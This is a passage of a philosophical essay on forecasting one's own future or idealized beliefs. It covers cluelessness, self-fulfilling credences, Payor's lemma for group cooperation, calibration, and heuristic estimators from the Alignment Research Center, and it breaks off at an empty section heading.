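The ideal self is supposed to have the same evidence as the person who consults it. Daoust argues in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that this is sometimes impossible. His example uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

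Suppose you make this mistake, read the study and learn that you are not ideally rational. You sensibly decide to trust your own judgments of probability less and ask other people more often. You want to know how close this comes to what your ideal self would do with the same evidence. But part of your evidence is that you are not ideally rational, and Daoust argues that an ideally rational self can't know this about itself, because nobody can know something false. He allows that it might have misleading evidence that it was flawed.

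The guesser has knowledge of this kind too. She knows that she drops digits in long division and tends to give up after the third page. These habits matter a great deal to what she should conclude if her own long division finds no factor, though they don't affect whether her number is prime, which any ideal self could tell her. An ideal self that never dropped a digit would not need to allow for such mistakes.

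Daoust considers replacing the ideally rational self with an omniscient agent who believes every truth, but this doesn't explain why the ideals of rationality should matter to ordinary people. Another option is to stop treating the ideal as a version of oneself. A flawless adviser could know that the guesser drops digits and tell her how far to trust her calculations. This fits Hedden's view that a verdict is worth following because of its quality, not whose it is.

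### More than one ideal

Even a flawless reasoner needs a starting assumption. Suppose you know nothing about a bent coin except that it landed heads in all three of its tosses. A standard starting assumption, which treats every possible bias as equally likely, makes the chance of heads on the next toss 80%. Another respectable assumption, which gives more weight to extreme biases, makes it 87.5%. Both calculations are faultless and use the same evidence, so someone who wants to match her ideal self's credence first has to know which assumption that self makes.

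Clifton raises this doubt about his own rule. To say what the ideal self believes, one has to describe a process of reflection that settles, among other things, how to choose such starting probabilities. He cites Carlsmith's argument that no single process is privileged. Two processes that consider the same arguments in different orders might arrive at different principles. Asking the ideal self which process is best doesn't help, because different ideal selves may each recommend the process that produced them.

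Carlsmith developed this argument mainly for values, while considering the view that a person's idealized attitudes determine what is good for her to pursue. On that view, nothing outside the idealization process can show that it went wrong. This problem is smaller for beliefs about the world. After three thousand tosses, the two starting assumptions about the coin give almost the same answer, and there is a fact about how it will land that neither process determines. In arithmetic, every ideal self reaches the same answer.

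The difficulty remains when there is little evidence. Hedden holds that each body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of opinion, but he accepts that virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power can conflict, with no correct way to weigh them. He suggests that the rational response is then to hold a set of probabilities rather than choose one. For the bent coin, this would mean holding both 80% and 87.5% in the set, without settling on a number in between. If the ideal self's opinion is indeterminate in this way, a forecast of it should be indeterminate too.

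### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The guesser could average over her later verdicts because she could list every way the search might end. Often a person cannot make such a list. In 1900, someone wondering what would most affect the next century could not have given a credence to nuclear war, because she had never thought of a nuclear weapon. Clifton mentions a principle called Awareness Reflection, from a 2021 book by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, under which a person should defer to a version of herself who has conceived of more possibilities. But she must somehow form an opinion about that version's verdict without knowing what those possibilities are.

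DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody can make such a forecast on the largest questions. His argument concerns people who want to do whatever is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. To prefer one project to another on these grounds, they need at least some reason to expect that an ideal self, able to weigh all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value. If their understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no grounds for expecting the ideal self to favour either project. He thinks our understanding of the whole future is that vague, so the comparison can't justify choosing either one.

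The vagueness comes partly from possibilities that people haven't conceived of and partly from the ones they have. For example, "machines take control of the world" covers an enormous range of futures, some far worse than others, and a person who imagines it has not specified which. The ideas that occur to people are also a biased sample, since people notice what interests them. People who have tried to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a project they favoured look harmful, or the reverse.

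DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown considerations are equally likely to favour either side and so cancel out, because not knowing which side they favour is different from knowing that they balance. Each newly discovered consideration is also some evidence about the ones still undiscovered, which would upset any exact balance.

He therefore represents the value of a project by a range. Suppose that project A beats project B by 5 units of value on one reasonable way of filling in the gaps and loses by 3 on another, with no reason to favour either way. Someone who averaged the two results would choose A. DiGiovanni would leave the difference as a range from −3 to 5 and call the projects incomparable. If they were equally good, adding a guaranteed bonus of one unit to B would make B better. But the bonus only shifts the range to between −4 and 4, so the projects remain incomparable.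 Ranges do sometimes allow comparison, just as you can know that one building is taller than another without knowing the exact height of either.

Many people feel strongly that one project is better, and might treat that feeling as a forecast of what their smarter self would believe. DiGiovanni thinks such feelings deserve trust when a person understands how the outcome comes about and has a record of success in similar cases. An experienced nurse may be able to judge which of two clinics will treat more patients. Nobody has that understanding or track record for a policy's effects on civilization after it has spread to other planets. This problem is worse than the one where a coin decides which proof you find, because there you know that your verdict is independent of the truth and can stay at 50%. Here it is unclear whether the feeling tends to point towards the truth, away from it or neither.

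Clifton thinks his own rule leads in the same direction. People who keep asking what an ideal reasoner would think may end up much less sure of their projects, because that reasoner would have considered vastly more hypotheses and might use quite different concepts. He thinks this is a good argument for highly indeterminate beliefs. But DiGiovanni's argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to an ideal self, so rejecting Ideal Reflection would not be enough to answer it.

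### Replies to the argument from cluelessness

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which invited essays and comments on this argument. *Cluelessness* here means having no justified view of which action would have better consequences overall.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes a difficult question from one about which nobody could form any reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated. Difficult questions are common, but examples of them do not establish the much stronger claim that reasonable expectations are impossible. The essay argues that ending inquiry on that basis is premature, and recommends more humility about the argument for cluelessness too.

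Another reply uses a chess analogy. A beginner may have no idea what a grandmaster would play in her position, but she can still have good reasons for a move, such as that it defends her king. This analogy may not help much against DiGiovanni. Millions of games have shown that defending the king usually helps, so the beginner has some reason to expect the grandmaster to approve. DiGiovanni accepts that there are real reasons in favour of particular projects, but he denies that anyone can tell whether they outweigh the reasons against them.

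Some critics think a person should follow her intuition about which project is better even if it is right only 51% of the time, provided that mistakes do no more harm than successes do good. They are right, so the dispute is over whether anyone is justified in assuming even that much accuracy. Supporters of intuition point to forecasters who predict next year's politics better than chance, even though every year is new in some ways. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but he also points to biases in which hypotheses occur to us, and he thinks there is no principled way to say which consideration is stronger.

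Critics also ask how uncertain someone must be about the consequences of their actions to count as clueless. People choose careers, found companies and vote without precise models of what will happen, and nobody calls them clueless. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks this happens when we compare effects on the whole future but not when we choose lunch. This standard is reasonable, but it has to be applied to particular pairs of actions, and some pairs may pass. The history of surprises gives good reason to doubt confident claims about which policy will most benefit people in a million years, but less reason to think that no two actions could ever be compared. One critic argues that they can be compared in at least some contrived cases.

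You can safely ignore the argument only if you know what seemed best before you considered it. The case for ignoring it is that if it is wrong, you should do whatever seemed best before, and if it is right, nothing you do could be shown to be worse. But people who reject the argument at different steps disagree about what seemed best. Someone who thinks we should set aside consequences we are clueless about will probably favour projects that help people soon. Someone who thinks we should always make a best guess about the whole future will try to include every remote consideration she can find. And even if the argument is right, you can still have reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as honesty and compassion, and those may not favour the project you had in mind.

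## Forecasts that change the belief they forecast

A self-forecast can come true just because the person adopts it. Suppose a mathematician predicts that in a year she will be 93% confident in a conjecture X. Following the reflection principle, she adopts 93% now. She then works on other things, and a year later she is still 93% confident because nothing has changed her mind. Her prediction was exactly right even though she never had any evidence for X.

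A prediction of 12% would have come true in the same way. People can usually test a self-forecast by waiting to see what they later believe, but that test is worthless here because the forecast produced that belief. She would instead have to check her forecasts against whether the conjectures turned out to be true. She is also worse off than if she had just forecast her present opinion, because she now holds an opinion she had no reason to adopt.

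A forecast of 93% is harder to defend if she plans to work on X. Suppose she tends to hold on to her opinions, so her credence next year will be halfway between what she believes now and what the work supports. Suppose also that she expects the work to support 60% on average. If she adopts 93%, her expected later credence is 76.5%, which doesn't match her forecast. If she then adopts 76.5%, she should expect about 68%. The only forecast she can adopt and still expect to match is 60%, the average she expects the work to support. This is true however stubborn she is, as long as the work has some influence on her.

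### When believing changes the odds

The mathematician's forecast affects what she will believe about X, but it can't affect whether X is true. The truth of some other claims does depend on what people believe. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber gives the example of a student who plans to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date. He thinks she can tell from his manner whether he expects her to say yes, and that this may affect her answer.

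Let x be his credence that she will say yes, and suppose he knows that the chance of a yes is 0.2 + 0.6x. If he is 93% confident, the chance is 75.8%. When he notices this, he should lower his credence to 75.8%, but that lowers the chance to 65.5%. If he adjusts again, the chance falls to 59.3%. His credence and the chance agree only when

x = 0.2 + 0.6x,

which gives x = 0.5.

This value is a fixed point of the formula, which means that putting it in gives the same value back. Reaber argues that a rational person who knows her own credence in such a case must be at a fixed point. Otherwise, her credence in the claim would differ from the chance she knew it had. His argument relies on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that a person who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. The formula already gives the student 50%, so he doesn't need to forecast his own state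 of mind.

A formula can also allow every answer. In another of Reaber's examples, the king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Every morning you read a prisoner's case history, and the king measures your credence that he will execute the prisoner. He then executes the prisoner with exactly that chance. Since the chance always equals your credence, every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. If you forecast that you will be 93% confident and adopt that figure, it will match the chance, but so would 7%, so you can't choose between them by self-forecasting.

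Reaber considers rules for choosing a fixed point, such as taking the one nearest to 50% or the one farthest from it. The second is better for accuracy. If the penalty for error is the squared distance from the truth, your average penalty as the king's adviser is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50%, about 0.01 at 99%, and zero at 0 or 100%. You would therefore be most accurate if you were certain of either an execution or a release. Reaber finds it implausible that rationality requires such extreme beliefs, and he suspects that it offers no informative rule.

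Philosophers disagree about whether you may simply pick one. David Velleman seems to allow something close to it. His critics insist that a rational belief must respond to evidence, and he replies that they are generalizing from ordinary cases, where believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. Reaber leans towards Velleman but admits he has no decisive argument. He doesn't see what the critics' rule would achieve, since following it would not make anyone's beliefs more accurate or better calibrated. He also suggests that after many mornings you might come to think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate. That seems the best description of what you would be doing, and your credence would then reflect what you wanted for the prisoner rather than what you had learned about him.

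Some formulas have no fixed point. Suppose the chance of a claim is 90% if your credence in it is 50% or less, and 10% if your credence is higher. Whatever credence you adopt, you will know that it is wrong. This depends on the sudden jump at 50%. In 1954 Herbert Simon pointed out that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, there is at least one fixed point. He was writing about election forecasts, which can change the result by drawing voters to the underdog or the leader. His argument implies that a forecaster can normally publish a figure that will still be right after voters have read it. Reaber thinks real people are unlikely to face a sudden jump, partly because nobody can measure a credence that exactly.

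But Reaber also describes a game that needs no exact measurement. Some time after noon, a woman will ask you whether your noon credence in a claim was more likely above 50% than not. She will make the chance of the claim about 10% if you answer "above" and about 90% if you answer "not above". You plan to answer honestly. If you settle on a high credence, you can foresee that your answer will make the claim unlikely. A low credence fails in the same way. The best you can do is to stay near 50% until noon and then move toward 10% or 90% once you know what you will answer. Reaber worries that even this may not be fully rational.

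### Payor's lemma

Groups often face a similar problem. Suppose three neighbours could share the cost of a well, and each will pay only if she expects the others to. Whether they get a well then depends on whether they expect each other to pay. A short theorem by James Payor shows when such a group can prove that it will cooperate.

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, published the theorem and applied it to groups. Let x be the claim that everyone in the group cooperates. As before, □x means that x is provable, which here amounts to the group having verified it. The group is trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if it verifies that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. Payor's lemma is:

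If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

If it is provable that the group will cooperate once it has verified its own trustworthiness, then it is provable that the group will cooperate.

The proof needs two rules about the system. If it proves A, it also proves □A. And if it proves that A implies B, it also proves that □A implies □B. The proof then takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This is a truth of logic, because a group that cooperates does so whether or not anyone has verified it.
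2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by the second rule. If the group has verified that it will cooperate, it has verified that it is trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption that the group will cooperate if it verifies its trustworthiness.
4. □x → x. Lines 2 and 3 together show that verified cooperation leads to cooperation, so the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Since line 4 has a proof, the first rule shows that the group's trustworthiness is provable.
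6. x. By lines 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

Line 3 comes from how the members make decisions. In Critch's version, a group of three agents counts a claim as verified only if each agent's own proof system proves it. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. If all three can prove this, all three cooperate, as line 3 requires.

A reader of Demski's later comparison of the two theorems likens this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do. Signing one is easier than donating unconditionally. Each person controls only her own payment and can commit it without first finding out whether the others will pay. The lemma corresponds to the guarantee that the project gets its money if everyone signs.

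The guesser can't use the lemma to find out whether her number is prime, because her decisions don't affect the number. The neighbours, in contrast, can make line 3 true by their decisions.

### The older route through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to self-trust, but it can also help a group cooperate, as it did with the two FairBot programs. The group acts on verified cooperation in the Löb argument, but on verified trustworthiness in Payor's. Critch estimates that Payor's proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor's proof also avoids the self-referential sentence that Löb's proof has to construct.

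*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares the routes differently, by counting the nested imagined situations each argument requires. The shorter argument is easiest to follow with a definition from *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026). A player betrays you if she defects even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player defects if and only if it is possible that her opponent will betray her.

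Suppose Ann and Bob are both provably fair, and Ann defects. Then there must be a possible situation in which Bob betrays her, meaning that he defects even though her cooperation is provable. Since Bob is fair, it must be possible in that situation for Ann to betray him by defecting. But her cooperation is provable there, so she can't defect. This is a contradiction, so Ann cooperates, and the same argument applies to Bob.

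This argument uses two nested situations, while the one using Löb's theorem uses four. The writer who compares them finds two more natural because, when he thinks through such problems, he imagines the other person imagining him and goes no further.

But the shorter proof doesn't give the players a new strategy. *Is there only one FairBot?* finds that Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to that of the original FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose Ann can prove that Bob will cooperate. Then she can prove the weaker claim that he will cooperate if her own cooperation is provable, which is all Payor's condition requires. Conversely, suppose she cooperates because she can prove the weaker claim. A comment under Critch's essay shows that it must then be provable that her cooperation is provable. Together with the weaker claim, this proves that Bob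 will cooperate.

The players also need their proof system to be consistent. A fair player should defect against an opponent who always defects, but an inconsistent system proves everything, including that this opponent will cooperate. In the comments on the 2026 comparison, its author admits that he had missed this and had to assume consistency to show that his player would defect.

### Credences in place of proofs

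People rarely have proofs about one another, so the lemma would be more useful if it worked for high credences. Löb's theorem does not work for them. In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski explains that under the theorem, trusting one's belief about x amounts to believing x. This does not hold for credences, since the guesser can be very confident that her credence of 1.8% in "prime" is accurate without thinking that the number is prime. Demski adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile even between agents that use proofs. It can fail because one agent reasons from slightly stronger axioms than another, even if both are highly confident in both sets of axioms.

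Demski's earlier essay, *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), uses □x to mean that the credence in x is above a fixed threshold, say 90%. It assumes that whenever the system proves a claim, the system also proves that the claim has probability 1. It also assumes that whenever the system proves that A implies B, the system proves that B is at least as probable as A.

Löb's theorem needs something stronger. Suppose you are just over 90% confident in A and just over 90% confident that A implies B. Your credence in B might be barely above 80%, which is below the 90% threshold, so you can't keep combining beliefs as you could combine proofs. Line 2 of Payor's proof avoids this problem. Since x logically implies □x → x, □x → x is at least as probable as x, and is above the threshold whenever x is. The other five lines work as before.

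The result depends on the assumptions being consistent, and Demski asked readers to check his mathematics. An agent could satisfy both assumptions by giving every sentence probability 1, including contradictions, but nobody would want such an agent. Demski could exclude it by requiring contradictions to have probability 0, but he did not show that the assumptions would still be consistent for an agent that can make statements about its own credences. The 2013 result by Christiano and his co-authors doesn't settle this, because it gives an agent accurate knowledge of what its credences are, and Demski's proof requires knowledge of the rules they follow.

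Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that the probabilistic lemma holds in the 2013 system, which is known to be consistent. The argument assumes that the system can prove every sentence to which it gives probability 1. A reader objected that this is false, and gave as a counterexample a sentence that amounts to "You are less than certain of this sentence". The 2013 system has to give this sentence probability 1, which makes the sentence false, so the system can't prove it. Kumar later added a note calling the essay's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

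The objection undermines Kumar's argument but does not show that the lemma fails for credences. In November 2025, Demski was still unsure how to turn the lemma into a general method for making decisions under uncertainty. LessWrong's entry on Payor's lemma, last edited in May 2026, still lists a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

Even a sound version might establish less than it seems to. Another reader of Kumar's essay considered agents that only probably cooperate when their conditions are met. If each of three agents is 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all three do is at least 70%. The group might then be able to prove that its credence in cooperation is above some lower threshold. But that would only show what the group believes. Whether we should expect it to cooperate still depends on whether its credences are accurate, and the guesser has to ask the same about her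 better self.

### What is left without the forecast

*Loeb's theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* uses party invitations to put this kind of reasoning into everyday English. "You are hereby invited" refers to itself, as the sentence in Löb's proof does. Critch cautioned that arguments in ordinary language are basically never theorems. People are not perfectly rational in any precise sense, so the premises can all be true and the conclusion still fail to convince anyone. The three neighbours might all agree that they can trust one another, and one might still back out when the bill arrives.

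Expectations can also bring about something nobody wants. Depositors who withdraw their savings because they expect everyone else to can ruin a sound bank. The reader who suggested the assurance contract makes the same point about the lemma, that a willingness to bring x about once x seems likely helps only if x is good, and is otherwise a kind of fatalism. A group should therefore ask whether it wants an outcome before letting a shared expectation bring it about.

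A self-forecast needs support that does not depend on the forecast itself. One way to check is to set the forecast aside and see what support remains. The guesser would still have the scarcity of primes and the results of her search, so she can keep her 1.8%. The student would still know how Laila's answer depends on his confidence, which is enough to justify 50%. The mathematician who predicted 93% would have no support left, so she should return to the credence she had before the prediction.

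## How much confidence the intuition deserves

Even a self-forecast with independent support can mislead a person in two ways. She may mispredict what her smarter self would conclude, and that conclusion may be false. She needs a separate estimate of each error, because she measures the first by comparing her forecasts with her later conclusions and the second by comparing those conclusions with the truth.

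### Two errors

Suppose the mathematician has worked through 1,000 similar yes-or-no questions and reached "yes" on 300 of them. Before starting each one, she wrote down the verdict she expected. She had expected "yes" for 240 of the 300 (80%), but also for 210 of the 700 that ended in "no" (30%). She therefore reached "yes" in 240 of the 450 cases where she expected it. If she expects "yes" on a new question of this kind, she should put the probability of reaching that verdict at 240/450, or about 53%.

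The probability of a "yes" is only 53%, even though she foresees 80% of her "yes" verdicts, because most of these questions end in "no". A modest rate of false alarms therefore produces almost as many wrong "yes" forecasts as right ones. The intuition is still useful, since the probability was 30% without it. If she had expected "no", the probability of a "yes" would have dropped to 60/550, about 11%.

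The second error matters more when she can predict her verdict well. Suppose she is 95% sure that a month's work would lead her to "yes", and that 90% of her finished verdicts are right, whether they are "yes" or "no". There is an 85.5% chance (0.95 × 0.9) that she would reach "yes" and be right, and a 0.5% chance (0.05 × 0.1) that she would reach "no" and be wrong. The true answer is "yes" in both cases, so her credence in "yes" should be the sum, 86%.

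In general, let p be the probability that her verdict will be "yes", r the share of her "yes" verdicts that are right, and s the share of her "no" verdicts that are right. Then

credence = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s).

If r and s are both 90%, her credence can't go above 90% or below 10%, however sure she is of the verdict. The same correction pulls every figure towards 50%, so the 53%, which is already close, only falls to 52.7%.

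The probability that a test will label a number prime can differ greatly from the probability that the number is prime. Suppose a guesser has a number with no prime factor below 1,000 and will later run a test that labels every prime correctly but mislabels 5% of composites as prime. Of 1,000 numbers like hers, about 18 are prime. The test would label those 18 prime, along with about 49 composites, so only 27% of its "prime" verdicts would be correct, though all its "composite" verdicts would be correct. She should therefore expect a "prime" verdict with a probability of 6.7%, but her credence that the number is prime should stay at 1.8%.

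The formula also assumes that the mathematician's earlier forecast adds no information once she has the verdict. This can fail, because a surprising verdict may be more likely to be wrong. Suppose her verdicts are right about 92% of the time when they match a forecast like this one and only half the time when they don't. She is still right 90% of the time overall, but her credence should now be about 90% instead of 86%.

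### Asking the same intuition twice

Before the mathematician consulted her intuition, the odds of a "yes" verdict were 3 to 7. She forecasts "yes" in 80% of cases where the verdict turns out to be "yes" and 30% of cases where it turns out to be "no", so a "yes" forecast multiplies the odds by 80/30, or 8/3. The new odds are 8 to 7, which is the same 53%.

She has done no mathematics all day, but after lunch she asks herself again and still expects "yes". If she multiplies her odds by 8/3 again, they become 64 to 21, and the probability rises to 75%. A third "yes" would raise it to 89% and a fourth to 96%.

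Multiplying again would be right only if, among questions with the same verdict, a first "yes" did not make a second one more likely. That could be roughly true if the second "yes" came from a colleague who had never discussed the question with her, but it can't be true when it comes from her and she remembers what she thought in the morning. If she always repeats her first answer, the second "yes" leaves the odds unchanged. If she sometimes reconsiders, it may raise them a little. Suppose that after a first "yes" she repeats it 90% of the time when the verdict will be "yes" and 75% when it will be "no". The second "yes" then multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the probability from 53% to 58%.

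Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice when it appears as two different opinions. A mathematician may feel that a conjecture is true and also feel that she could prove it, and count these as two pieces of evidence when one feeling produced the other. Two colleagues who agree with her may have learned their hunches from the same teacher, in which case their opinions are not independent.

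### Calibration as the absence of predictable error

If a person is calibrated, nobody who knows only her credence can predict whether it is too high or too low. Suppose instead that only 60% of the claims she is 70% confident in turn out true. Anyone who knows this, including her, can improve on her 70% figure by subtracting ten points.

Other information may still reveal her errors. Suppose the mathematician gives 70% to each of 100 conjectures, 50 about numbers and 50 about shapes. If 45 of those about numbers and 25 of those about shapes turn out to be true, she is perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 are true. But anyone who knows a conjecture's subject can predict whether 70% is too low or too high. Her average squared penalty is 0.21. It would have been 0.17 if she had said 90% for numbers and 50% for shapes.

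So she should be calibrated, and her errors should also be impossible to predict from anything she has taken into account, including the subject of the question and her own first impression. Some mathematicians have tried to turn this into an exact rule for reasoning about mathematics, where the answer is already fixed but has not been calculated.

### Estimates that stop short of proof

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with the idea of a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a mathematical claim or quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on those arguments. Nobody has yet built a satisfactory one. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator would always give an estimate and revise it as arguments come in.

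The estimator needs a default for things it knows nothing about. The default named in the paper's title is to treat two events as independent, and so multiply their probabilities, until an argument shows how they are related. For example, a number near 10,000 has about a 1 in 9 chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime a little over 1% of the time, so there should be about one pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four: 10,007 and 10,009; 10,037 and 10,039; 10,067 and 10,069; and 10,091 and 10,093.

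Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why such an estimate may be wrong. One is chance, since a range where we expect one pair may easily contain none or several. The other is that the two events may be related in a way nobody has noticed. For example, 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The same method, which ignores this relation, predicts about one such pair in that range and, with probability 1, infinitely many altogether. For twin primes, the known relations raise the long-run estimate by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Without a proof, nobody can rule out a further relation that changes the estimate completely.

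The estimator's probabilities account for chance but not for unnoticed relations. The same seems true of many intuitions. A person may feel certain because every consideration she has thought of points the same way, but that feeling doesn't account for those she has missed. She can account for them only with outside evidence, such as how often new considerations have turned up late in similar problems.

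The 2022 paper lists six properties a good estimator should have. One is that repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate, which rules out the mathematician's mistake after lunch. The authors knew of no estimator that had all six.

They deliberately did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, attractive as that property would be. Suppose each of A, B and C is either 1 or −1, and nothing favours either value. The estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and a valid argument has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chose arguments to mislead could usually do so. A person who only imagines reasons for the answer she wants may mislead herself in the same way.

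### An estimator that cannot foresee its own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of 101 through 120. Without any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, so its average is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90.

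The square root of 101 is 10.049875..., so its sixth digit after the decimal point is 5, and the estimate rises to 90.5. The next calculation gives a 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the correct sum. The first estimate was 12 too high, which is an ordinary error because the sum of twenty random digits typically differs from 90 by about 13. Before the calculations, the estimator could expect an error of about that size but could not tell its direction.

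The simplest version of the rule is called iterated estimation. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator's estimate based only on Π′ should equal the expected value, given Π′, of its estimate based on all of Π. That expected value is called a self-forecast. This is the expected-value form of the reflection principle, applied to more reasoning instead of more evidence.

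A second rule, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator see no correlation between its errors and any of its earlier estimates. Suppose the mathematician notices that her final answers tend to be too low when her first impression was high. She could improve them by moving back towards the first impression, so she has not yet made full use of it.

An estimator can satisfy both rules and still be bad at estimating. It could detect when a question is about its own later estimate and return its current one, much as the mathematician once copied her present credence into her forecast. The rules are also hard to use when designing an estimator, because even the simplest test includes the estimator's own code in the question.

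Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a different test, which requires the errors to average zero over a known collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen clues. The mathematician's errors, for example, were correlated with the subject of her conjectures. The test ran into trouble when the researchers combined several estimates of the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a grid with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, or 10. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it for large grids, but there are quick estimates. For this grid, an estimate using only the row totals gives 10.5, one using only the column totals gives 12, and one using only the grand total gives 12.5.

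A weighted sum of the three estimates can pass the test, but for some grids with no negative numbers it gives a negative answer, which is impossible. It is more natural to multiply the first two estimates and divide by the third. Here that gives 10.08, very close to the truth, but it fails the test because its errors don't average to zero. For another quantity, even finding the right weights for two simple estimates has been proved to belong to a class of problems that nobody can solve efficiently.

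They also regard the choice of problems to average over as arbitrary, and this may be the hardest difficulty to avoid. It also arises for a person with a track record. The guesser's record on 300-digit numbers differs from her record on numbers that end in 7, and she can't tell from either record which one she should use. Christiano and his co-authors still think that some exact rule about unpredictable errors should exist, but the paper ends without one that satisfied them.

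### Reasons and records

Most of them worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to find rare, dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 ARC took up a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*. The group wants to use the structure of a calculation to make estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same computing time.

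*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses an example to show how the two methods differ. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 do. Sampling puts the share at 52%, because we assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. In the structural method, we presume that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 checks then settle only those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate for the whole billion stays almost exactly at 50%. Mathematicians have proved that the share is close to half, so the structural method does better here. It would do very badly if the numbers were related in a way we hadn't accounted for.

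Knowing an event's structure helps most when the event is rare. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in a billion billion. We could check the three rates with a few million trials, but we would need about a billion billion to see the disaster itself even once.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for one simple kind of neural network. Its method estimates a network's average output by calculating how the signals are distributed at each layer, without running the network on any examples. In networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. But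 these networks were untrained, with random weights. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, which gives only its author's view, the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

A person can also judge her own intuition by its track record or by understanding why it works. Twenty successes in a row are too small a sample to show whether she goes wrong once in a thousand cases. If she knows why her hunches work, she may be able to judge how reliable they are in cases she hasn't met. But she can be wrong about why they work, so she should prefer to have both a track record and an explanation.

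### Correcting for a known record

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a rule for using such a record, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* sets out. It begins with a calibration curve. For each credence x that a person might have in a claim A, the curve gives the objective probability y that A is true when she has that credence. Roush's rule is

Pr(A | her credence in A is x, and the curve gives y at x) = y.

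If a person is 90% confident in a claim and learns that such claims of hers are true 75% of the time, she should lower her credence to 75%. This rule follows from the assumption that her credences should obey the axioms of probability and David Lewis's principle that a credence should match a known chance.

The correction can go up as well as down. Someone may be overconfident when she feels 90% sure but underconfident when she feels 60% sure, if 65% of those latter claims are true. Her first opinion still matters, because it determines which point on her calibration curve to use. If she isn't sure of the curve, she can average over the possibilities. For example, if she thinks her 90% claims are equally likely to be true 75% or 85% of the time, she should settle on 80%.

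Other philosophers have worried that such rules treat good and bad reasoners alike. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that it supports a claim, and Ana wrongly concludes that it supports the opposite. They then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Under one proposed amendment, both should be 60% confident in the claim that the evidence really supports. But Ana doesn't know which claim that is, so she can't follow the amendment. She can follow Roush's rule, because it starts from the opinion a person actually has. That seems the right choice for an intuition, since the person who has it can't check the reasoning behind it.

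A person can also be wrong about her own credence. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a readiness to act, which may differ from what the person sincerely says. The mathematician may say she is 90% sure of a conjecture and still refuse to spend a month on work that depends on it. Her record can still be useful if she is consistent. If the curve shows how often claims are true when she *says* 90%, she should look up the figure she would say, even if she would bet more cautiously.

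She can correct for both errors at once if she has a record that compares her forecasts directly with the truth. If 86% of the claims she forecast at 95% were true, she can adopt 86% without separating wrong forecasts of her verdict from wrong verdicts. She needs a separate record for each error when she has often found out what her verdict was but rarely whether it was true.

### Corrections of corrections

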